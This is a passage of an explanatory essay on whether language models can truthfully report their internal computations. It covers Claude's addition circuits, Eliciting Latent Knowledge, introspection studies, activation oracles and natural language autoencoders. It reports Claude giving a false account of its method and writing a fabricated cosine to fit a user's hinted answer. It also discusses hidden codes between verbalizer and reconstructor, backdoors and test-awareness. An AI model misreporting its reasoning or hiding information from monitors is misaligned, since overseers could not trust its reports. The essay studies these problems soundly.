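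At least some of the remainder may be describable. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activation. The line-length study suggests one way a remainder can arise. Ten dictionary features reproduce the counting curve closely but with small kinks, because they approximate a smooth curve with a few fixed directions. That error comes from the tool, and researchers can describe the curve itself. Nobody knows how much of GPT-4's remainder arises this way.

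Researchers would get better evidence if they chose the mechanisms before anyone knew whether they could be explained. They could take a model, list the internal patterns that strongly affect some behaviour it performs well, draw a hundred at random, and publish the result for every one. A description could use words, formulas, code or diagrams, and would count as a success if it was much shorter than a listing of the parameters and predicted what the model does with new inputs and under new interventions. As a control, the same teams would try to describe planted mechanisms of similar size with descriptions written in advance, as in FIND, so that any failure could be compared with their usual performance.

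If several independent teams explained most of the planted mechanisms but all failed to explain another one, that mechanism would be a serious candidate for one that is hard to describe. The networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside would be a good place to start. They are tiny, they get every sum right, and each has only 59 × 59 possible inputs, so a researcher can check a proposed explanation against the network's output on every input.

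## Can a model report the method it actually uses?

Language models reply fluently when asked how they reached an answer. Researchers at Anthropic checked one such reply against the model's features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

### A false account of a correct sum

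The researchers traced the features that led to the answer and found a different method, which uses two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the total. In it, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92. The other path deals only with last digits and works like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer without carrying a digit.

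Claude's account was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the tens digit came from the estimate of size, and the researchers found no carried 1. Their method traces only part of what a model computes, so it can't rule out a faint carrying step elsewhere. They found the same features active in the bare sum and in the conversation that included the explanation, so Claude had not switched methods between the two.

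The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text where few people would think of addition, such as journal citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The journal began around 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959. The model uses the 6 and the 9 to predict that the year in a citation will end in 5. When the researchers swapped in a feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude's description of carrying doesn't mention this wider use.

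Claude learned to add and to explain addition from different training signals. When the training text contained a sum, the optimiser adjusted Claude's parameters to make the right total more likely, whatever steps produced it. Claude learned to explain addition by predicting what people write when they explain it, and they write about carrying. Neither kind of training checked whether Claude's explanation matched the features it uses to add. Later training on human ratings probably didn't help, because a rater would find the account of carrying clear and correct.

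A transformer's design doesn't rule out a true report. While the model writes its explanation, its attention heads can still read what earlier layers computed at the positions of the sum, including traces of both paths. But training did little to reward using those traces in the explanation.

A model's written working sometimes matches its features, but working that doesn't match can look equally convincing. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it finding the root of 64, as its text implied. In another problem, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and then multiply by 5. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote a cosine of 0.8 as though it had calculated it, but its features showed it dividing 4 by 5.

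### Translating what a model knows, or predicting what a person would say

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system predicted this, so its activations contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the owners see nothing wrong. The owners decide to train a reporter, a component that reads the system's activations and answers questions about them.

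The reporter could learn to put the system's information into words, or it could learn to predict what a person who saw the camera footage would say. If the diamond is gone but still appears in the footage, a reporter that learned the first method would tell the owners it is gone, while one that learned the second would tell them it is still there.

The owners can only train the reporter on questions whose answers they can check, such as those about ordinary days with no thief. Call this set of questions C. If the owners never make mistakes on C, then for every question q in it,

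translator(q) = predictor(q) = the correct answer,

and the two reporters have exactly the same training loss. A million more questions from C would not change that. If the owners do make some mistakes, the predictor has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes. Which reporter the optimiser finds then depends on which is easier to learn. A model trained on human writing already contains a great deal about what people say, whereas a translator needs a link from each internal state to the right words.

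Claude's answer about carrying is what a predictor would give. If the model had used the school method, a translator would have given the same answer, and nobody could have told from the text which one produced it.

The hardest case is an unprecedented method. A translator would have to compose a description that no text contains, and a person who graded answers by how sensible they sounded might well mark it wrong. The predictor would give the nearest familiar method and get full marks. But because the two reporters give different answers in this case, anyone who already knows the method can use it to test which reporter a model has learned.

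### Reporting numbers that nobody wrote down

Some reports do contain information that human text could not have supplied. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky economic choices without describing the choices as risky. The models could then say that they were risk-seeking. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for more precise reports.

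They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision, so that Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options on offer differed in five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher value of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where the x's are the option's attributes on a common scale and the w's are the weights. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 40 for floor area and −70 for ceiling height, and that the other attributes are equal. A condo with 0.9 for area and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 36 − 56 = −20. One with 0.4 and 0.2 scores 16 − 14 = 2, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the lower ceiling. Nobody could have guessed that from ordinary tastes.

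The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned, which correlated with the true weights at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

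In a second round, they gave the models correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Then they tried 100 new characters the models had learned nothing about, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about things like which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights their choices revealed.

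| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report weights, tested on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first two rows are the best evidence. The original models' guesses were almost useless, so the trained models must have used something they learned from the choices. The scores after training to report are close to the best that researchers have found in people, which is about 0.80. The last two rows are harder to interpret because a model's default preferences are not random, so a good guess about ordinary tastes would get part of the score.

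It is less clear that the models were describing a method. The researchers listed the attributes and asked for a weight for each, so they had supplied the form of the explanation and the models filled in five numbers. They also didn't look inside the models. They checked the reported weights against choices, and a network can choose as though it were adding up weighted attributes while computing something else, just as the clock and pizza networks compute the same sums in different ways. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, they tested only for behavioural faithfulness. Plunkett and colleagues are careful not to claim that the models inspected themselves. Training on the choices might have taught the models to state the weights correctly without any self-inspection.

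### Training a model to explain its own internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used questions about a model's internal states and took the correct answers from interpretability tools. If q is a question about a target model M, and T(M, q) is the answer that the tool gives, training makes that answer more probable by minimising the average of

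−log p(T(M, q) | q),

where p is the probability that the explaining model assigns. Researchers have since built systems that put whole activations into words, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

For questions about features, the researchers took a direction from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and inserted it into the explainer's prompt as if it were the vector for a word. The explainer had to describe the kind of text that activates that direction. The first column of figures below gives the scores on 1,550 features held out of training. For these, another language model judged how closely each description matched the existing label. The other columns cover whole activations and differences between two activations, neither of which the explainers had trained on. There the score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between how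 strongly text should activate the direction according to the description and how strongly it does.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
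| The same, with its activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than the much larger model did, and it needed only 0.8 per cent of the examples to roughly match the method that copies the most similar label. Transfer to whole activations was modest. The untrained model already scored 43.3, although the researchers counted the best of its five attempts.

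The researchers also asked explainers to predict the results of interventions. For example, while Qwen3-8B processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the next word will change and, if so, to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 64 per cent of the time after training, compared with 54 per cent for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5 per cent for Qwen3-8B before training. In another test, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change without it. The scores, in the same order, were 83, 58 and 9 per cent. About half of the answers depended on the hint, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases.

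Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. Each explainer therefore described the model it had been before training, so strictly speaking, no model here explained itself.

The two kinds of question also differ in how much they can teach an explainer. The correct answers about features were existing English labels, such as "city names". If a feature marked a distinction that nobody has a word for, its label would probably be a familiar phrase that fitted badly, and training would reward the explainer for repeating it. Questions about interventions avoid this problem because researchers can run the intervention and check the answer, even if no person could have guessed it. But an answer such as "the output changes to Italy" gives only the result of a computation, and an explainer could learn to predict such results without being able to describe the steps.

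### Whether these reports amount to introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence for introspection in language models is weaker than it looks. They set two conditions for introspection. A report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, and it must come from a state that represents something about another internal state, such as "I reached that answer by guessing". An accurate report can still fail the second condition. For example, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large could be right most of the time without monitoring anything.

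Singh and colleagues re-examined several experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had labelled sentences by where the model's activations fell along some direction, given the model labelled examples, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a small classifier with access only to the input's word vectors matched or outperformed the model. When they chose a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

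In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model a prompt that contradicted a fact it knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France was Rome. The model had to rate how strong each belief was inside it on a three-level scale. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the fact and 54 per cent about the false claim. A classifier that received only the word vectors for "France" and "Rome", with no indication that there was a conflict, scored 50 and 55 per cent.

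Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, with few false alarms, and the input can't explain these successes. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added trials in which they left the activations alone and filled the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" the concept. Two models that had passed the original test also reported injections in many of these trials. The models still failed to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts when they could choose "prompt manipulation" as an answer. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified real injections 40 per cent of the time and attributed them to the prompt 38 per cent of the time. The models may only have noticed that something was odd.

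Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's version of Claude, which is not available outside Anthropic. They object to interpreting the results so far as introspection, but they think researchers could probably train models to tell the two cases apart. They cite a version of Qwen2.5-32B that, after training for the task, detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms.

They did not rerun the Plunkett or Li studies. They call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but point out that the models may have recalled a stored fact about their preferences, as a person can know their blood group without inspecting any blood. In response to Li and colleagues, they argue that a model has an advantage in explaining its own activations because it receives them in the code it already uses, while any other model first has to learn a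 conversion. This advantage comes from the architecture and doesn't require a special ability to monitor oneself.

Li and colleagues' own results support the argument. Llama-3-8B explained its successor as well as the successor explained itself, and aligning a larger model's activations with the target's nearly tripled the larger model's score on whole activations. They also propose that similar activations lead to better explanations, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the result.

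A defender of trained explanations can also reply that an explanation doesn't need introspection in the strong sense. The railway company wants to know what feature 2071 does, and an accurate description would be just as useful if it came from a model closely related to its complaint sorter. I see no problem with that reply for features that already have good labels. For an unprecedented method, the architecture argument is a more serious objection, because easy access to an activation gives the explainer the information the model holds at one step, but the explainer may still describe the steps the way people usually do.

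### Which states can reach the model's words

A model can only report states that influence what it writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, looks for these states with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The tool measures how a model's activations affect its later output, on average across many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the activations are "poised to verbalize", in the words of MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026).

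A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when someone nudges each input slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in an activation at one layer, and the outputs are the numbers from which the model finally scores each possible word. Averaging over many contexts gives one table J for the layer. If u is the vector that the model uses to score a particular word, the lens assigns that word the direction

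v = Jᵀu,

and the word's score for an activation h is v · h. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, use the same direction when they apply the lens to an Italian model. Suppose that an activation contains just two numbers, 3 and 1, and that v for "Italy" is (0, 2). The score is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. If the direction for every word starts with 0, the 3 has no effect on any score, however large it is.

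Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use the name J-space for the representations that the lens finds. According to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers. Its patterns are smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations, but the model can use them flexibly. For example, once "France" is active in J-space, the model can retrieve the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding reasoning abilities. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts therefore depend mostly on states outside J-space.

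Those are the states a model is least likely to be able to report. The size estimate Claude makes when adding may be one of them, which would help explain its false account, but someone would have to test this guess with the lens.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the boundary of J-space offers a concrete way to ask how much of a model's internal organisation can be put directly into words. But it is a poor guide to the limits of what people can describe, since researchers worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line without needing the model to describe the process. The lens can also miss a state that makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, because the effects average out to zero even if the state matters every time. And because the lens scores words already in the model's vocabulary, it could show a new concept only as an odd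 mixture of existing ones.

Davide and Collovà offer some evidence that information can be present in a model without controlling its output. A probe on Minerva-7B distinguished truth from falsehood with 77 per cent accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction never restored a correct answer that the model had suppressed. Deleting the lens direction for the false word restored 11 out of 25. The comparison is uneven, because deleting the false word's direction is a more obvious way to restore the correct answer than deleting a direction that separates truth from falsehood.

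### How to tell a true report from a familiar guess

A decisive experiment needs methods that the researchers know, that no text describes, and that can't be inferred from the model's answers. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights fail only the third requirement, because anyone can estimate them from enough of the model's choices. A model's method for addition modulo 113 could meet all three.

One way to add two numbers modulo 113 is to multiply both by 7, add the results, and undo the multiplication. Multiplying by 97 undoes multiplying by 7, because 7 × 97 = 679, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113. For 5 + 4, the steps give 35, 28 and 63, and 63 × 97 leaves a remainder of 9. With 3 in place of 7, the steps give 15, 12 and 27, and the answer is again 9. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works, so we can't tell which one a model uses from its answers, even if we have all 12,769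 of them.

The researchers would train copies of a language model to add in this way, each with its own random multiplier, by rewarding both the right answers and the right intermediate values at a chosen layer. The training would include no text about the method. They would then change those values to confirm that each copy depends on them. In a copy that multiplies by 7, replacing the 35 with a 42 should change the answer from 9 to 10.

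Next, the researchers would ask each copy how it got its answer. A model that predicts human answers would describe ordinary addition. If the researchers asked it for the multiplier, it would have a 1 in 112 chance of guessing correctly, and so would an outside model that had seen every sum.

A copy might still pass by recalling a stored fact about itself. To check, the researchers could train one copy to use both 7 and 3 as multipliers. They would select the multiplier for each sum by changing an early activation, and nothing in the text would indicate their choice. A stored fact would then be right only half the time. The copy might also learn to report the selecting signal instead of the steps, so on some sums they would paste in only the intermediate values, without changing the early activation.

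In the final test, the researchers would train the model to report multipliers accurately, then give it a different kind of method, such as splitting each number into random parts and combining the parts in an unusual order. They would grade its report by using it to predict the results of new interventions, so a plausible but inaccurate report would get no credit. A translator should be able to describe the new steps, perhaps clumsily, while a predictor would describe carrying, or name a multiplier because that had worked before.

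## Can activations be translated into text, and how would we know?

Researchers who don't trust a model's account of itself can try to read its activations instead, and several tools now turn an activation into a paragraph of English. Nobody reads activations the way a bilingual person reads German, so the makers of these tools can't check a translation by reading it against the original and need another way to tell whether it is good.

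### What makes a translation correct

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein studied AI agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one task, each agent drove a car and could not see where the other car was. The researchers had no existing translations of the messages to learn from. They proposed that a message and a sentence mean the same thing if both lead a listener to the same belief about the world.

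Let b_m(s) be the probability that a listener gives to situation s after receiving message m, and b_x(s) the probability after hearing sentence x. Leaving out an average over contexts, the best translation of m is the sentence that minimises

D = Σₛ b_m(s) log(b_m(s) / b_x(s)),

which is 0 if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that after some message, the listener thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other car is in the north and a 20 per cent chance that it is in the east. If "I'm in the north" would make those figures 90 and 10, D is 0.04. If "I'm turning" would make them 50 and 50, D is 0.19, so the first sentence is the better translation.

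This method always returns a sentence, even when none fits well. If a message marked a distinction with no English name, the method would return the nearest English sentence, and a large D would show that the translation missed something. But Andreas and his colleagues built the game themselves, so they knew which situations the messages could be about. An activation in a language model resembles a message from earlier layers to later ones, and nobody has a list of the situations the later layers distinguish.

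Two other tests work without such a list. Researchers can check whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, or whether it correctly predicts what happens when they change the activation. A text can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the railway company's complaint sorter has just read a letter about a cold carriage on the 8.14 from York. The text "A complaint about the heating on the 8.14 from York" might be enough to rebuild the activation almost exactly, because hardly any other letter fits it, but it doesn't indicate that the letter will go to a human agent. The text "Feature 2071 is strong, and suppressing it would keep this letter away from a human agent" predicts the effect of an intervention, but it fits thousands of other letters, so nobody could rebuild the activation from it.

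### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. To train one, researchers record activations in a situation where they already know the answer to some question. For example, they may have told a model to bring up a paradox about quantum mechanics later in a conversation. They insert an activation from that conversation into the oracle's prompt, ask what the model is going to talk about, and train the oracle to answer correctly. Afterwards they can ask the oracle questions they can't already answer, such as whether the model suspects that it is taking a test.

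This training needs correct answers, so it only covers what researchers can already put into words. The oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

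### The round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to work without questions or known answers. It consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model being studied, but the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

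The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The software inserts the activation where that vector should appear, as though it were the vector for a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives these passages inside another fixed prompt, and a final adjustment converts the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

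If h is the original activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance between h and R(z):

L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

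An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages of ordinary text off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each passage a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about Korean history stops in the middle of the phrase "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", and Claude's summary mentions the need to complete the name. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

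The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training then makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor is trained directly to reduce its errors on the same descriptions.

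Without a further constraint, the pair could drift into a private code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the penalty that discourages this. It compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word with those it had after the warm start. Leaving out some rescaling, the verbalizer learns to maximise

−‖h − R(z)‖² − β × (drift from the warm start),

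where β sets how much accuracy the training gives up to keep the original style. By the end, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### What the text gets right

To test whether an explanation was related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times.

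The researchers then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction Δ, which they added to Claude's real activation h at the line break:

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

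Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but Claude could see in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and pushed the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. The edit did not specify odd numbers as the desired output, so this is better evidence that the text described something Claude used in choosing. However, Claude's preference for even numbers in this setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

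The text can also help researchers find faults in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the verbalizer's text described the writer as Russian even before that word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

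### What the text makes up

The explanations also contain many false statements. For the passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of nearby words, so they recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes. Training made the reconstructions more accurate but did not reduce the rate of false claims.

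Both checks on the claims compare the explanation with the original passage. If an explanation describes the model as planning to mislead somebody, there is no passage to compare it with. Repetition is also weaker evidence for such a claim, because a verbalizer that tends to attribute plans to models might do so at every word.

The text might also carry information in a hidden code, such as a particular choice of synonyms that only the reconstructor can decode. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the FVE much. Shortening an explanation to a few sentences reduced it more, but that also removes ordinary information. Most of what the reconstructor recovers therefore seems to come from the plain meaning of the text.

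Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Replacing an explanation with an outside model's paraphrase typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as replacing it with an explanation of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent as far. But 5 per cent of the paraphrases moved it more than 25 per cent as far, and Denamganaï could not tell which ones by reading them.

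### Why the text sounds familiar

The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable, but they also keep it close to familiar ways of speaking. Claude wrote its summaries without seeing any activations, so it was guessing what a language model would pay attention to, much as the reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* could learn to guess what a person would say. The verbalizer starts by imitating those guesses and then loses reward whenever it departs too far from their style. Even their layout of short paragraphs with bold headings lasted through the rest of training.

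If an activation contained a distinction nobody had named, a verbalizer could describe it in a long and unusual combination of words, but the penalty discourages unusual wording and the text must be under 500 tokens. It could use an ordinary word in a private sense, as Gemma seemed to do with "lack", but then a paraphrase would destroy the information. Or it could leave the distinction out and accept a slightly larger error. We should therefore expect this training to produce fluent explanations full of familiar concepts whether or not the activation contains anything unfamiliar.

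An experiment by Zhang and Turner, described by Denamganaï, shows that training an autoencoder to reduce reconstruction error does little to correct implausible claims learned at the start. They first trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on summaries full of implausible claims. The FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. Another language model judged 7.6 per cent of the claims from the first autoencoder to be plausible, and 0.7 per cent of those from the second. Both figures are low, and a claim that sounds implausible may still be true, but the reconstructor could evidently learn to use either kind of text.

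Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that some information may be impossible to verbalize. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Researchers may be able to detect the trigger in the activations even though the model can't state it. The verbalizer starts as a copy of that model, so it may have the same difficulty, at least with states outside J-space. The team saw no sign of this in their own audits.

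They also say that the method shows what an activation encodes at one point, but not the algorithm that produced it. In the network that adds modulo 113, a perfect description of one activation might give the angle for the sum without showing that the network computed it by combining two other angles.

### Seven times twenty-four

An independent experimenter tried to use the method to recover an algorithm anyway, by applying the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to multiplication. Qwen writes its answers one digit at a time, so the experimenter could read an activation for each digit. For 7 × 24 = 168, the explanations for the first, second and third digits included 9 × 12 = 108, 2 × 8 = 16 and 12 × 14 = 168, respectively.

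Each of these products has the right digit in the right place: 108 begins with a 1, the second digit of 16 is a 6, and the third digit of 168 is an 8. Across all the problems, the digit in the substitute product matched Qwen's digit 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenter shuffled the explanations. This suggested that Qwen might find each digit by using a different multiplication whose product has the same digit in the same place, which would be a very strange and possibly unprecedented method.

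But the verbalizer is a full copy of Qwen and can multiply too, so it might have completed a half-finished calculation from the activation. A simple probe on the same layer identified the digit only 50.8 per cent of the time, although the right digit was among its top three guesses in 90 per cent of cases. The activation therefore contained a good deal of information about the digit, but the verbalizer may still have done part of the calculation.

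The experimenter next looked at 137 cases in which Qwen wrote a wrong digit. The explanation pointed to the same wrong digit in 88 of them and to the correct digit in only one. A verbalizer that was solving the problem properly by itself should have found the correct digit more often. This is good evidence that the text reflects Qwen's own errors, but it is less conclusive about where the calculation happened, because a copy of Qwen might make the same mistakes when it finishes the same sum.

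Finally, the experimenter edited the explanations. If an explanation pointed to a 6, they changed every 6 in it to a 7, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and put it back into Qwen. Qwen then wrote a 7 only about 5 per cent of the time. Making a larger change to the activation in the same direction usually ruined Qwen's output before Qwen produced the intended digit.

Researchers at Anthropic offered a partial explanation for this failure. Qwen may not have settled on a digit by layer 20, where the autoencoder works, so even a perfect edit there might do little. When the researchers pasted in activations from other multiplications at layer 20, the answer changed little, but by layer 24 the pasted activations determined it.

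None of this shows how Qwen multiplies. The substitute products may only be the verbalizer's way of conveying a digit to the reconstructor. The verbalizer's training rewards text in the style of Claude's summaries, so it could reasonably write "9 × 12 = 108" for that purpose even if Qwen never multiplied 9 by 12. The products it stated were also usually wrong for the multiplications it gave, which would be odd if Qwen's method relied on them. Researchers found the number helix in GPT-J by fitting formulas to activations and pasting in the results. The English explanations have not yet led to a comparable account of Qwen.

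### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Other researchers tested whether the explanations could reveal the steps of a longer calculation. They gave three open models about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions and had them answer immediately, with no written working, so any reasoning had to happen in the activations. The researchers then read the explanation of the last activation before each answer.

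One of the best results came when Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant material. Such cases were rare. The explanations gave a reasonably clear reason for the error in only two of the 763 problems Gemma got wrong.

In one of the two, Gemma had to find the smallest whole number n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are non-prime numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited the explanation to describe the correct problem and shifted Gemma's activation to match, it answered 6.

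Gemma's corrected answer is weak evidence that the text had identified the mistake, for two reasons. First, Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Second, almost any edit may be enough to correct some wrong answers. When the researchers tried similar edits on 65 problems, they corrected 11, and when they used the edit from a randomly chosen other problem, they corrected 10.

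The researchers could not rule out that the verbalizer may recover the topic of the problem and a likely answer, then fill in steps to connect them. They also tried an activation oracle on another model, Qwen3-8B. The oracle's accounts were cleaner than the autoencoders', but some were fluent solutions to a different problem that had the same answer.

The results also show that an average FVE can hide specific failures. For the easy problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved, the researchers compared each reconstruction with the average activation over the whole set of problems. The average activation was closer to the real one in 29 of 39 cases. Much of the error was the same for every problem, and after the researchers corrected for this, most reconstructions did better than the average. But the autoencoder hardly responded to changes in a problem's numbers.

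An autoencoder can fail in this way and still have a high FVE, because FVE measures variation across all kinds of text. Suppose the variance of the activations is 100 overall but only 3 within any one kind of text. An autoencoder that never wrote more than "arithmetic problem", "recipe" or "news report" could then reach an FVE of 0.97, but it would be useless for learning how the model solved a particular arithmetic problem.

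### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction is the wrong kind of evidence for an explanation. In their example, a text describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor. The second part describes what the state does, and training doesn't test whether it is true.

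If someone changed the second part of the description to say that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. A false description that barely changed it would score about as well as the true one. Researchers could distinguish the two by suppressing the state, which should make the model blunter if the state softens bad news, but there is no reason to expect that effect if the state estimates social class.

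Šekrst and Geld argue that the mouse experiment does not answer this objection. Editing the text changed what Claude wrote, but they say this shows only that the words pick out a state with some influence on the output. The evidence for a description of what the state does came from the change in Claude's writing, not from the reconstruction score. They suggest using the same procedure as a routine check, in which researchers edit one claim in an explanation, push the activation in the resulting direction, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

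They also apply the objection to tests of whether Claude knows it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations mentioned evaluation more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. We would expect these results whether Claude represented the belief that it was being tested or had a state that merely responded to artificial-looking prompts. The verbalizer could describe either state as suspicion of a test.

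The objection applies to anyone who takes a high FVE as a reason to believe a particular sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly avoided this problem when using their tool, because they supported their case studies with other methods.

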